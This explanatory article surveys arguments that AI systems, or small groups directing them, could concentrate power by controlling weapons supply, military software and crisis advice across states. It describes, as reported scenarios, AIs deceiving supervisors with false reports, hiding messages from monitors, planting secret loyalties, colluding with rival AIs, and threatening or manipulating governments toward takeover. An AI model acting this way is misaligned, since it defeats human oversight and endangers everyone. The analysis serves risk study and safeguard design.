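# Concentration of power through AI control of weapons supply and crises across several countries

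## The claim and its six steps

Armed forces are adopting artificial intelligence (AI), computer systems that do work that used to need human judgement. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes software sold by defence contractors that assigns tasks to drones and proposes attacks to soldiers. Some contractors have formed partnerships with the companies that build the most capable AI models. One fear is that AI systems, or a few people directing them, might come to control the supply of weapons and the handling of conflicts in several countries at once, and use that position to weaken states and take power.

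The strongest form of the claim is that, over a number of years, many countries come to buy weapons through AI systems, run the weapons on AI software and consult AI advisers in a crisis. A few systems handle most of these tasks, because they are much better than the alternatives and a state that refuses them falls behind its rivals. Whoever controls these systems can then arm one government and withhold weapons from another, disable part of an army, or slant the advice a president uses to decide whether to fight. They do not need an army at the start, because the states weaken each other by fighting. By the time governments realize what has happened, they would need the same systems to resist.

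No published work appears to defend the whole claim. Its parts come from separate writings on AI systems that seize control, coups carried out with AI, and military uses of AI, and someone who accepts one part may well reject the next. The closest work is probably *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025), in which Bales argues that harms such as disinformation, cyberattacks and growing inequality could worsen one another and weaken society's ability to respond. The result could be an extreme concentration of power, or an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from human governments for their own ends. But Bales aims only to show that this is plausible enough to study, and the paper's discussion of weapons focuses on biological ones. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), which examines how the US government could detect and respond to AI threats, comes closer to discussing war, but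 only in passing. Its list of possible takeover scenarios includes AI systems that team up with terrorist groups or hostile states to make a great-power war more likely.

### Power and extreme power concentration

Power is an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. Stead and Hobbs adapted this definition from the German sociologist Max Weber in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. It includes unused abilities, so a company that could stop a country's ammunition deliveries has power over that country even while every shipment arrives.

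Extreme power concentration goes much further, with one actor or a small group gaining enough power to disempower most people in a way that nobody can contest or reverse. Stead and Hobbs break this into acquisition, disempowerment and entrenchment, and they count a scenario only if it contains all three. First, AI must help the actor acquire power, for instance because the actor has sole use of the best models or has hacked systems that others run. The actor must then use that power to disempower a majority of people. In the military case, this could mean automated surveillance and enforcement, or a lead over rival states so large that their deterrents stop working. Finally, the disempowerment must become entrenched. Rulers have always needed generals and officials who might turn on them, and ordinary people have had some say because states needed them as workers and soldiers. If AI replaces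 all of these people, the usual ways of removing a ruler disappear.

This high bar is why the claim has to involve several countries. Hadshar writes in *Extreme power concentration*, a profile of the problem for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that taking over one government would not be enough. Even the strongest government today shares control over important decisions with many other institutions. A coup in one country could still be a step towards extreme concentration, or the last step if power had already become very concentrated.

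Stead and Hobbs list dependence on technology under entrenchment, since a society cannot drop its AI systems once they are essential or the alternatives have gone. When the systems run weapons, dependence is also how the actor gains power in the first place. A state that keeps a second supplier therefore makes it harder for the actor both to gain power and to entrench it.

### Who ends up in control

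The claim comes in three versions, which differ in who, if anyone, means it to happen.

In the takeover version, the AI systems are misaligned, meaning that they pursue their own goals, which their developers and users did not intend, and they gather control over weapons to help them reach those goals. In Patel's podcast interview *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, the researcher Carl Shulman describes one route. An AI that has escaped its supervisors offers technology to countries that lag behind in AI, in return for sites and labour for robots and server farms that the AI controls.

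In the small-group version, the AI follows instructions, and the danger comes from the people who give them. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) analyzes this danger for a single state, and defines an AI-enabled coup as one in which a small group uses AI to seize or entrench power over a state. Coup plotters have always needed soldiers, who can refuse to take part. Machines built to obey one person would remove that obstacle.

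Control can also drift to AI without anyone intending it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that competition is enough to cause this. Those who keep humans in charge of decisions lose ground to rivals who hand the decisions to machines, and institutions that no longer need people gradually stop serving them. Fujimoto and Benz count this process among the military risks that arms control should address. In the World Peace Foundation's *Is Superintelligent AI Already Waging World War X?*, Alex de Waal quotes a similar worry from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, that leaders might come to rely on AI so heavily that the models "accidentally take over the world". De Waal thinks a handover has already happened, but to the AI companies and the politicians allied with them, which is much closer to the small-group version.

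*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that accounts like the drift version assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while human influence shrinks. That assumption looks less likely to hold for armies than for offices, because a war can destroy data centres and cut off chip supplies, although war also gives armies their strongest reason to automate. The drift version also may not fit the definition above. Most people lose power in it, but possibly no actor gains any, so the outcome might be terrible without being a concentration of power.

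One version can lead to another. Forethought warns that plotters might unwittingly use misaligned AI, in which case their coup could succeed for a while before the AI seized power from them. Researchers also disagree about which threats to focus on. Hadshar's announcement, *new 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*, describes the profile as an interim overview, not a consensus. Even among people who worry mainly about deliberate seizures of power, some are thinking of the head of an AI company and others of a head of state.

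### Four kinds of control over weapons

An actor can own weapons, supply them to others, run the software inside them, or advise the people who use them. These roles give different kinds of control, though writing on AI and war often treats them as the same.

Whoever owns weapons can use force directly, without persuading anybody, but needs factories, bases and fuel, which other states can find and bomb. An AI system starts with none of these, so the AI in the scenario Shulman described to Patel has to bargain for them.

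Supplying weapons gives a supplier leverage, the ability to change a buyer's conduct by giving, withholding or threatening to withhold supply. Leverage usually works slowly because the buyer can still use the shells it has stored when deliveries stop. It has until its stocks run down to find another source or give in.

Whoever runs a weapon's software can use that control immediately, even on weapons the customer has already paid for. In October 2026, Ukraine reported that a new restriction had stopped its terminals for Starshield, a military satellite service, from working on fast-moving platforms, which hampered its use of interceptor drones (Gray, 2026, *Palantir says it cannot shut off NATO AI system*). Starshield is a communications service, not an AI system, but the restriction made drones that Ukraine already had less useful. Palantir, an American company whose AI software NATO uses,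 then assured Europeans that its system has no "kill switch". Even if that is true, whoever maintains a piece of software may still be able to degrade it or change what its users see.

The terms on which a company provides software matter too. In February 2026 the Trump administration cut the AI company Anthropic off from government contracts after it declined to relax its limits on using its models for mass surveillance inside the United States and for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. The Pentagon soon signed deals with other AI companies. But *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) cites reports that the military was struggling to remove Anthropic's model, Claude, from critical systems, and in late October it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement. So a state can overrule a software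 supplier, at least when it is as powerful as the United States and other suppliers are ready to step in, but it may not be able to do so quickly.

Advising gives an AI the least formal control, since a human still decides, but it can influence the earliest and largest decision, whether to fight. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, expect governments to use decision-support systems (software that gathers intelligence, proposes targets or recommends actions) more and more directly in that choice. They point to automation bias, the human tendency to trust and follow what a computer recommends. An adviser whose recommendations people rarely question has a good deal of power, even if it commands nothing. Erskine and Miller worry that leaders will credit software with judgement it lacks and let it take over the leaders' own responsibilities. They do not themselves fear an AI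 that escapes human control.

### The six steps

For the full claim to come true, all six of these conditions must hold:

1. AI can plan and act across organisations for long periods with little direction. For example, an AI system might negotiate with parts makers, book freight and adjust production for months while a manager reads a weekly summary.
2. Weapons supply, or the software that runs weapons, comes to depend on few such systems. Most of a country's drones might need regular updates from one company's AI and be unable to fly without them.
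3. Intelligence and decisions in crises come to depend on few such systems as well. A defence minister might have ten minutes, and a single AI assessment, to judge whether an attack is under way.
4. The dependence spans several states, through shared or cooperating systems. Five allies might all plan their operations with the same program.
5. The systems or their masters use the position for their own ends. A company's owner might hold back updates from a government that is about to regulate the company.
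6. States fail to notice, or to regain control in time. Auditors might find the problem after two years, when building a replacement takes five.

The three versions differ most at step 5. In two of them, a misaligned AI or a small group would exploit the position on purpose. In the drift version nobody does, so step 5 requires only that the systems keep following incentives that no government chose and produce results that none wanted.

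Dependence across several states (step 4) probably gets less attention than it deserves. Allies have already begun to share systems. Rozouvan, in *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven*, reports that the alliance bought Maven, an AI system, from a single source in only six months, and that nine NATO nations were already using it. Fujimoto and Benz describe an American programme to link military command through AI, which the United States is extending to key allies. But enemies seldom buy their command software from the same company, so an actor would need more than a large market share to steer both sides of a war.

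In the takeover version, that could mean the AI systems of rival states working together without their governments' knowledge. Shulman suggested to Patel that the systems could coordinate through messages hidden in ordinary web pages or scientific papers. A small group would have to get into the rival's systems by hacking, or by planting a secret loyalty, meaning a hidden disposition to serve one person or group. All of this requires far more than one popular product spreading among allies. An actor who controlled only one alliance's systems could still do great damage, for instance by disarming its members or pushing them into a war, but would face an opponent whose systems it did not control.

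The last step combines two different failures, which are not noticing a loss of control and not being able to regain it. In Europe the difficulty is regaining control, since governments have already noticed their dependence. *Europe hunts for Palantir alternatives as militaries seek to limit US dependence* (Siebold, Loeve and colleagues, 2026) reports that European defence ministries want to rely less on American technology, and on Palantir in particular. Yet some government and military officials say that Europe has no exact equivalent with the same scale and operational experience, according to The Jerusalem Post's *European defense firms challenge Palantir as militaries seek US alternatives*. Noticing would be the difficulty with a secret loyalty, which Forethought expects to be very hard to detect when the developer is far ahead of the people who inspect its work. Kulveit and colleagues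 add that people who do notice may struggle to coordinate, because companies that profit from automation can spend their gains on influencing policy and public opinion. Hadshar gives the main reason for hope, which is that almost everyone stands to lose from extreme concentration, including most of the people who are powerful now.

### Harms that need fewer steps

Much could go wrong without all six steps. An accidental war requires only that governments let AI shape or trigger their decisions in a crisis, which is part of step 3. Erskine and Miller give the example of autonomous aircraft or submarines whose encounters lead to unintended escalation, a rise in the level of threat or violence. This could happen even if the two sides used entirely different systems from competing suppliers.

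Destabilising a single state takes more, but still doesn't require step 4. One supplier with control over the country's weapons software (step 2) and a reason to use it (step 5) could leave a government defenceless at a bad moment. A coup would also require the plotters to keep control long enough to consolidate power, which is step 6 on a national scale. Forethought notes that a few battalions have been enough in past coups when they could keep other forces from intervening, so control over a fraction of an automated force might be enough.

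Smaller disasters could also change the odds of larger ones. Bales argues that a society already dealing with cyberattacks, unrest and disinformation is less able to spot a new threat and agree on a response, which would make step 6 more likely. But Bales also grants that a dramatic accident could have the opposite effect by frightening governments into regulating AI carefully while they still can.

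## How AI systems could gain control of arms and conflicts for their own ends

Holden Karnofsky's early essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, argues that a sufficiently advanced AI could beat every army in the world at once. Most arguments about weapons assume a less capable AI, because in them governments provide the force themselves, usually because they fear one another.

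### Offers to rival states

Carl Shulman's argument about bargaining, from his 2023 interview with Patel, begins after humans have lost control of the computers they use to supervise an AI. These computers run tools such as the training process that corrects the AI and the programs that inspect it. An AI that took them over could send back good reports while it prepared for something else. Shulman considers this takeover the critical moment and thinks that people might not notice it.

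The AI would still be vulnerable, because its servers sit in large buildings that a government could destroy. If it can wait, it might need to do very little to get protection. If the great powers distrust each other, each will want an automated army before its rivals have one, and the AI can help build these armies and then stop obeying. But the AI might be unable to wait, because a newer model could replace it or somebody could discover what it was doing. It would then have to make deals while humans still controlled the weapons.

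The AI's main asset would be knowledge. If the United States and its allies led in AI development, the system might approach outcasts like North Korea or great powers like China and Russia. The technology it could offer is "maybe worth as much as the planet", and it could hand some over at once so the buyer could check that it works. If two hostile states get the same offer and both refuse, neither gains on the other. But a state that expects its enemy to accept will not want to be left behind, so both may end up helping an AI that neither trusts. The AI could also threaten countries or individual leaders to discourage them from refusing.

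Patel doubted that any government would be foolish enough to help an AI build a robot army. Shulman replied that the AI would have plenty of arguments, such as that it meant humanity no harm and would treat its partners better than everyone else afterwards. He also said it would negotiate with more skill and more secret information than any human politician.

An AI might not need many allies. Shulman estimates that the ratio of losses in the opening battles of the two American wars against Iraq was about 100 to 1 in America's favor, and attributes much of this to accurate weapons. If an AI improved its partners' targeting by a similar amount, a small coalition could quickly become too dangerous to attack, which would give it time to build up its industry. Shulman compares this to the Spanish conquistadors, and Patel to the East India Company, both of which relied on local allies.

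Patel also pointed out that the Taliban and the Viet Cong had outlasted a far better equipped army. Shulman thought those wars showed that American forces could destroy any fixed position but could not suppress an insurgency within the ethical and legal limits they observed. An AI that controlled a country's phones and cameras might be able to suppress one fairly easily.

This argument mainly supports steps 4 and 5. It shows how one actor could gain influence over several states without selling them all the same product, since their rivalry gives each a reason to deal with that actor. It assumes step 1, and also that the great powers fail to agree on precautions, even though Shulman thinks all of them would obviously benefit from an agreement.

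The premise most open to doubt, which Shulman states explicitly, is that all the AIs in the world have been subverted and are on the same side. If even one had not been subverted, a government could use it to check what the rogue AI was offering, or perhaps to develop similar technology without making a deal. Shulman also grants that AIs that coordinated badly could end up in ruinous fights with each other. This kind of argument cannot settle whether AI agents would have such aims in the first place, which is a question for experiments.

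### Rival AIs that make a deal

Shulman's AI wins the support of states that have fallen behind. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, AIs capture the two leading powers instead. The authors wrote two endings and describe their goal as "predictive accuracy", but say they are not particularly attached to this path among the many they explored.

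In the story, an American company called OpenBrain is two months ahead of its Chinese rival, DeepCent. OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their best model, Agent-4, is working against them, but the evidence is circumstantial. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using it. One of the main arguments for continuing is that a pause could give China the lead. Agent-4 then designs its own successor, Agent-5, and makes it loyal to Agent-4 rather than to the company.

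In the scenario AI 2027, the AI system Agent-5 gains influence through excellent advice and skillful ordinary lobbying, without attacking anyone. Within months, most senior American officials rely on it. AI 2027 deliberately avoids claiming that an AI could talk anyone into anything, and says its story would still make sense if Agent-5 had only the political skill of a typical corporate lobbyist.

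In the AI 2027 scenario, the Chinese model DeepCent-2 works out in 2028 what the American model Agent-5 is planning, because it would do the same in Agent-5's place. The two AIs have different goals, but they agree to support each other against the humans. Agent-5 persuades the American military that China is using AI to build terrifying new weapons, and promises weapons that can resist them within a few months. In Beijing, the Chinese AIs make the same case about the Americans. American commanders put aside their discomfort about taking humans out of the loop. Both countries set up special economic zones where AI plans the factories, and by the end of the year the zones are producing a million robots a month.

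Once both sides are heavily armed, the AIs propose peace. The two governments agree in 2029 to replace both systems with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. Its stated goal is for both countries to flourish, but its actual goals are a compromise between those of the two misaligned AIs. It has no rival left, and it waits until 2030 before killing almost everyone.

The scenario shows how step 4 could hold even between enemies. The United States and China use entirely separate AI systems, and each government's AI betrays it. The scenario also shows how control over advice (step 3) could lead to control over weapons (step 2). Neither AI has an army in 2027. Each tells its government that the other side is arming, which soon becomes true, and gets an army as a result.

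The deal between the AIs is probably the scenario's weakest point, because both are skilled deceivers and neither has an obvious reason to trust the other. For the final deal, the scenario suggests that they could gradually replace themselves with a superintelligence that reliably keeps to a treaty. If one side broke the agreement when the replacement was 30% complete, it would have to fight that 30% of its own infrastructure as well as all of its rival's. According to the scenario, nobody can build such a system today, but it would become easy once people knew how to give it the goals they wanted. In the story the AIs have learned how to do this and the humans have not, partly because Agent-4 disguises its research. The AIs' cooperation therefore depends on a discovery that would also help humans to control AI, and on nobody else making it or finding out about it. The first agreement, in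 2028, comes before any replacement begins, and the story says little about why either AI would keep it. Other criticism concerns the physical side of the scenario. Kaveh (2026) argues in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* that it underestimates the time needed to move so much material around the world.

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) revises the earlier scenario by giving OpenBrain two strong American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each only one month behind, because several companies were close to the lead at the start of 2026. It also departs from the original slowdown ending, in which OpenBrain discovers that Agent-4 is misaligned and shuts it down. More competitors could make it harder or easier for AIs to gain control. A secret agreement is harder to keep among four or five AIs than between two, since any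 of them might gain by exposing the others. But a company with a one-month lead has less time to investigate a warning than a company with a two-month lead.

### Weapons that governments hand over

In both of these stories, the AI has to do some work to get an army. Khursheed's *Misaligned AIs could use killer robots to take over* (August 2026) argues that a misaligned AI may not need to seize the capabilities a takeover would require, because militaries are already handing them over.

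AI systems could gain military power by first taking control of an AI company. Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, doubts that a rogue AI could overthrow governments by force, but quotes the researcher Ajeya Cotra on how people imagine it happening. A group of rogue AI agents comes to run an AI company's operations and the development of its future models. If armies fully depend on those models by then, the agents control something the armies cannot do without. On this account, checking the weapons would miss the problem, because it started at the developer.

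Some evidence supports the premise that militaries are handing over important work to AI. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude, through Palantir's Maven system, to generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury. In May 2026 the US Defence Department agreed with seven AI companies to put their systems on classified networks, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *How AI-enabled Targeting Could Intensify Global Arms Competition*. Both examples are better evidence for step 3, dependence in intelligence and decisions, than for step 2, because an AI that lists targets cannot fire at them. The Autonomous Warfare Command, which the American military established in April, is closer to Khursheed's concern. According to Founders Pledge's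 *What happens when war gets automated?*, it is a sign that autonomous weapons have become a permanent part of conflict.

The process may stop before AI controls enough force to matter. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that leaders, especially authoritarian ones, do not want to give up their most consequential decisions. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also heads the Communist Party, can order the use of nuclear weapons.

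Yet the same leaders have a reason to automate the lower ranks. War Room (2024), the US Army War College's online journal, observes that totalitarian regimes have always had to fear their own militaries, and that autonomous systems make them less dependent on soldiers who might challenge them. An autocrat can keep making every important decision while replacing the people who might refuse to carry it out. Loyal machines would make the autocrat safer, but if the machines are misaligned, the autocrat has removed the only people who could have fought them.

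### Fewer people who can refuse

Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, explains more precisely why replacing soldiers with obedient machines is dangerous. Torges treats an army as a network in which each person, or node, breaks an order into smaller ones and passes them down. An order to take an island, for example, becomes thousands of instructions to steer ships, ready landing craft and fire at particular targets.

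A military chain of command works because almost everyone obeys almost all of the time, but each person in it keeps a little independence. An officer can question an order that makes no sense on the ground, carry out a reckless one slowly, or refuse one that is plainly illegal. If somebody near the top turns traitor, or an enemy sends false orders, the damage therefore does not automatically spread to everyone below.

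Automation removes the independence of military personnel, starting at the bottom of the chain of command. The US Air Force is developing drones that fly alongside a crewed aircraft and replace human wingmen, who could have hesitated. In the next stage, a lead drone receives a general objective, such as suppressing the air defences in one sector, and directs a swarm by itself. In principle, this could continue up the chain until one person commands a fully automated force. Compromising that person, or the software directly below them, would then be enough to take over or disable a decisive share of the force.

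Torges argues that the risk rises long before this extreme, because it depends on how few nodes control a decisive share. Suppose, for example, that an army has ten brigades and any six can take the capital. If each brigade has a human commander, a plotter must win over at least six people. If we arbitrarily assume that each commander has a 20% chance of going along and decides independently, the chance that at least six do so is about 0.6%. If one software system instead runs all ten brigades, and there is the same 20% chance that someone corrupts it or that it is misaligned, the chance of losing the army is 20%, around thirty times higher.

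| Who controls the ten brigades | What has to fail | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Ten human commanders | Any six of the ten | 0.6% |
| One system for five brigades, five human commanders for the rest | The system and at least one commander | 13% |
| One system for all ten brigades | The system | 20% |
| Five independent systems with two brigades each | Any three of the five | 6% |

Automating half of the army already creates most of the risk. Once the system runs six brigades, the risk reaches the full 20%. The four remaining commanders can refuse to join in, or can fight back, but they cannot stop the plotter from controlling a decisive share of the army.

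The example's 0.6% is too low for a real army, because officers do not decide independently, and many wait to see which side is winning. Software might also be much harder to corrupt than a person, but to be as safe as the example's ten commanders, its chance of failing would have to be only 0.6%. Nobody knows how to measure that chance for a misaligned AI, which might behave perfectly until a failure would matter.

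A foreign enemy could hack such a force, an insider could use it for a coup, or the autonomous systems themselves could turn on the government. Torges expects armies to concentrate control anyway, as a by-product of automation. They want more capability for less money, and a state whose enemy automates may feel it has to do the same.

This supports step 2 well, at least within a single country. The argument does not extend to step 4, because the armies of different countries may not share the same single point of failure.

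Some defence experts question whether control has to become so concentrated. Common Dreams reports that David Deptula, dean of the Mitchell Institute for Aerospace Studies, opposes a central command for autonomous systems because he thinks it would make them "less responsive to the commanders who need them most". Weapons contractors help to fund the institute. If lower-level commanders win this dispute, an automated army might keep many separate points of control. But this would not help much if every unit's drones ran on the same company's AI, because there would still be only one system to corrupt.

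### Safeguards from nuclear command

Nuclear states have had a similar problem for decades, because a handful of people control overwhelming force. Torges groups their solutions into three types that could also work for military AI.

The first is integrity of command, which means the force acts only on genuine orders. Cryptography can prove who sent an order, and engineers can harden the systems that carry it. The second is containment, which limits how much of the force any one node can reach. In the example above, five independent systems with two brigades each would reduce the risk from 20% to about 6%. But if all five share a hidden flaw, one attack could take them all, and the risk returns to 20%. An army that bought five products built on the same AI model would therefore gain little.

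The third type, soundness of command, involves checking the orders themselves. A force might require two people to agree before it acts, or the machines lower down might reject orders that fail a narrow test, such as whether they are legal. If there were a 20% chance that the person at the top would give a disastrous order, requiring a second, equally fallible person to agree would lower that chance to 4%, as long as the two judged independently.

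Commanders have good reason to want integrity and containment, because both protect their control from hackers and misaligned machines. Torges expects resistance to soundness, because it limits the commander's own control and usually requires the commander's agreement.

The race ending of *AI 2027* suggests that soundness matters for AI takeovers as well as coups by humans, and that the other two are not enough without it. Agent-5 persuades American commanders to give it a larger role, without forging any orders. Because the commanders' orders are genuine, a system that checked only who had sent them would let them through. A second person with the power to refuse might have stopped this, although probably not if that person was also taking advice from Agent-5.

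### Losing control without a plot

These arguments all depend on someone or something wanting power. Kulveit and colleagues think control could also drift to AI systems without any such motive, even if every AI did what its users asked.

The paper gives the state's need for taxpayers, workers and soldiers at least as much weight as elections in explaining why states pay attention to their citizens. Citing the sociologist Charles Tilly, it argues that this need pushed states to share power. A government that wanted a skilled workforce and a motivated army had reason to fund schools and extend political rights. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less, so they can more safely ignore most of them and use the money to keep elites and the military loyal.

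Soldiers and police limit a government in two ways. If it treats the groups they come from too badly, they may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. They can also refuse particular orders, as Torges describes. Kulveit and colleagues expect automation to weaken both limits. Ordinary people can revolt as a last resort, but a state with good enough AI surveillance might predict unrest and stop it before it puts any pressure on the government.

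Competition pushes states to automate, and AI officials appeal to rulers because they take no bribes and build no power bases of their own. For some time the results might look very good, with less crime, better services and higher tax revenue. Elections would continue and politicians would still hold office, but they would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass and how to write them. The people reviewing those systems might need yet more AI to understand them. In the paper's extreme case, the state ends up serving its own survival and treats its citizens as a threat or a nuisance.

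Kulveit and colleagues think that relying on a healthy part of society to rescue the others could backfire. For example, if AI takes most jobs, a government could tax the AI companies and pay everyone an income. People would then depend on the state for their living, which would give it more leverage over them at a time when it needed little from them.

The argument supports step 5 because a government with an automated army could fight for years without having to persuade anyone to enlist or accept heavy casualties. Public exhaustion, which has helped to end many wars, would matter less. The argument also supports step 6 because even if people noticed what was happening, they could no longer threaten a strike, a tax revolt or a mutiny. It applies to several countries at once because they all face the same competition, but this is weaker than step 4, which requires their systems to be shared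 or to cooperate.

The argument depends on the premise that states treat people well mainly because they need them. Institutions may continue to protect people even after that need is gone. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remains one, but it doesn't fully test the premise because it still taxes its citizens and needs them to work. It is also uncertain when states would stop needing people. Until automation is nearly complete, the state needs the remaining technicians, dockers and power-station workers more than ever, and a strike by a few thousand of them might have more effect than a national strike does now. But the experience of oil states suggests that a government could afford to buy the loyalty of such a small group.

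## How a small group could use AI to control arms and conflicts

People might also deliberately build a state that does not need its citizens. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, Forethought, April 2025) identifies three developments that could let plotters act without the soldiers, officials and workers who might refuse to help them: AI that openly obeys a leader, AI with a secret loyalty, and exclusive access to the most capable systems.

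### Coups without accomplices

A head of state could demand that government and military AI put the leader's orders above the law, perhaps by arguing that a commander needs quick obedience in war. Hadshar said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that if the leader later cancelled an election, much of the government's workforce might help, because it would be AI trained to serve that one person. Many of the officials and court staff who might have objected would already have lost their jobs to AI.

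A secret loyalty suits someone who has no authority over the army, such as the head of an AI company. This executive could tell the company's AI systems to hide a loyalty in the next model, which would then hide it in its successor. If AI did all the work, no other human would need to know. The state would be in danger once the company supplied its government with these models, and a company with a big lead may be one of the few able to do so. Forethought notes that researchers have already trained "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger appears and then act on a hidden goal. Those experiments show that a model can hide a goal, but recognising the right moment for a coup would take far more judgement than reacting to a trigger.

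If the plotters had exclusive access to AI systems much better than human experts at strategy, hacking, persuasion and weapons design, they wouldn't need anyone else to adopt their AI. Millions of copies could do work that used to require many people, any of whom might have gone to the police or the press.

Each development offers a different way to gain military force. A head of state with openly loyal machines could order them to surround the parliament. The executive would have to wait until the army had bought enough of the corrupted systems. Plotters with exclusive access could hack the drones and robots that an army already owns, or design new weapons and have machines build them. Building weapons is probably the slowest method and the hardest to hide, because it takes factories and materials. The other methods work only if the army has already automated much of its force. Forethought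 expects armies to automate cautiously at first, but thinks competition with other countries could rush them.

### From one country to several

*AI-Enabled Coups* deals with the seizure of one country. Taking control of several would require more, and a small group could do it in at least three ways.

A company could export military AI to many governments and build the same secret loyalty into every system. Each sale would give the company more power, but also add a buyer who might discover the secret. Suppose, for illustration, that each buyer has a 20% chance of finding the loyalty before the company uses it. If buyers inspect independently, the chance that the loyalty stays secret is 80% with one buyer, 33% with five and only 11% with ten, because a single discovery could warn all of them.

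Real inspections would be less independent than this. Buyers might use the same tests, or trust a certificate from the exporter's own government. Tech Policy Press' *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* describes states large enough to have serious military ambitions for AI but without the resources to own and control all the technology behind it. A state that cannot build such a system will probably also struggle to inspect one.

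Exports would mostly stay within one alliance, but computing services can also reach states outside it. During the war between the United States and Iran that began in February 2026, Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. According to Tech Policy Press, the data centres served clients "across the geopolitical spectrum". A company with such clients could affect states on opposing sides, but the strikes show that its buildings are easy targets.

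A small group could also use AI forces to keep friendly rulers in power. It could do this openly, because many rulers would welcome guards who have no local allies. Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, calls foreign guards the oldest protection against coups and gives the example of the Varangian Guard, which served the Byzantine emperors. In 2011, Abu Dhabi's crown prince paid half a billion dollars to a company run by Erik Prince, an American military contractor, to build a foreign battalion that could put down revolts. A supplier of robot guards could do the same for a dozen rulers at once. A ruler who had lost the support of the population and the army would then depend on the supplier alone, and would find it hard to refuse a request to join a war or stay out of one. The main limit on the supplier's influence would be a rival offering guards of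 its own.

The third way is to take over the leading country and expand from there. Forethought suggests that this might be the best strategy for anyone who wanted to rule the world, with the United States as the likely first target. It seems the most plausible of the three, because the new rulers would inherit an arsenal, control over AI exports, and allies who already used American weapons and software. But everybody would know that a coup had happened, and allies could start looking for other suppliers. Rivals with nuclear weapons could still threaten to retaliate, and conquering them would require a technological lead large enough to defeat their deterrents.

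Hadshar expects a seizure of power to be less dramatic than a takeover by an army of robots. In the scenario from the 80,000 Hours interview, the most capable organisations turn the public against their opponents and give others what they want in return for not interfering. Elections continue, but AI systems run by big technology companies help the parties choose their candidates, and a few very rich people decide the country's foreign policy. Such a group could decide which governments receive weapons and which wars the country joins without tampering with any drones. This is harder to recognise as a seizure of power because each part resembles ordinary lobbying.

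### Protection from the company that sells it

A company might not need a coup to gain power if armies had to buy its AI for protection. *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) compares this to police needing cars because criminals have them. Software developers already use AI to find and fix security flaws because attackers can use AI to find them. Cotra expects that people will also need AI to defend against fraud, propaganda and intelligent drones, until every country's armed forces depend on AI to defend them against the AI of others.

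Suppose one company pulls so far ahead that neither human institutions nor competing systems can defend against its AI. People might have to "rely entirely on *Claude* to protect ourselves from Claude", as Cotra puts it. The police and the army would have to keep buying the company's AI. If the company had trained its AI to obey the chief executive, the AI systems working for the government would in effect be double agents. The company could also refuse to sell its best AI to anyone and use it to develop weapons that threatened the American military.

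Cotra is writing mainly about the United States, but foreign armies would be in a worse position because they would need the same protection without any power to regulate the company or inspect its offices. This would satisfy step 4, dependence across several states, which could include each other's enemies if the company were willing and allowed to sell to both sides.

The argument assumes that good defence requires AI as capable as the attacker's. This is plausible for internet-connected software, where a more capable attacker can find a flaw the defender missed. It is less plausible for a missile launcher with no network connection, or for an order that two officers must confirm in person. Armies could keep some of their forces in this simpler form, but those forces would be slower, which would put them at a disadvantage against rivals who automated everything.

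### How a few months could become a large lead

In June 2026, Cotra wrote that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had stayed within a few months of one another for about two years. ChatGPT and Claude were fairly interchangeable, so a customer who distrusted one company could turn to another. This could change if AI greatly speeds up AI research, because a lead of a few months would then mean much more progress.

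For example, suppose one company's AI starts speeding up research three months before its closest rival's does. The table shows the gap between them in months of progress at the pace before the speedup.

| Effect of AI on the pace of research | Gap after three months | Gap after six months |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 3 | 3 |
| Ten times faster from the start | 30 | 30 |
| Pace doubles every month | 14 | 112 |

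In the last row, the leader makes 2, 4 and 8 months' worth of progress in its first three months, and 16, 32 and 64 in the next three. The rival stays three calendar months behind, so when it has made 14 months' worth of progress, the leader has made 126.

Such a pace could not continue for long, since research also needs chips and time for experiments. Once the leader reached these limits, the rival would catch up within about three months. The leader would therefore have only a few months to turn its advantage into something lasting. That might be enough time to hack an army's computers, but probably not to build an arms industry, unless AI also made factories much quicker to build.

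If AI does not speed up research much, Cotra's argument is much weaker. An army could use one company's AI to check another's, and a company that abused its position would lose customers. A president with loyal machines would still be dangerous, because that route doesn't depend on a lead over competitors. Hadshar also told 80,000 Hours that even without a huge acceleration, there are likely to be significant gaps between developers and long delays before organisations use new systems. Those delays could matter more to an army than the gaps. If a ministry takes two years to replace its software, it gains little from a competitor being only three months away from an equally good product.

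### Cotra's remedies

Governments could try to keep several AI companies evenly matched. Cotra thinks this would be hard to arrange and that a closer race would leave companies less time to make sure their AI was safe. Cotra is more interested in two other rules.

One proposal, from Cotra, would require companies to sell any model that they use internally, so that plotters could not keep the best AI to themselves. But some models are dangerous in the hands of the public. In *Essays*, an archive of his articles, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) recounts that in April 2026 Anthropic judged its Mythos Preview model too good at finding software flaws for general release, and offered it only to selected companies so they could repair their own systems. Under Cotra's rule, Anthropic would have had to sell the model to everyone or stop using it. The rule also would not make buyers equal,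 because a company with huge data centres can run far more copies than a small country can afford.

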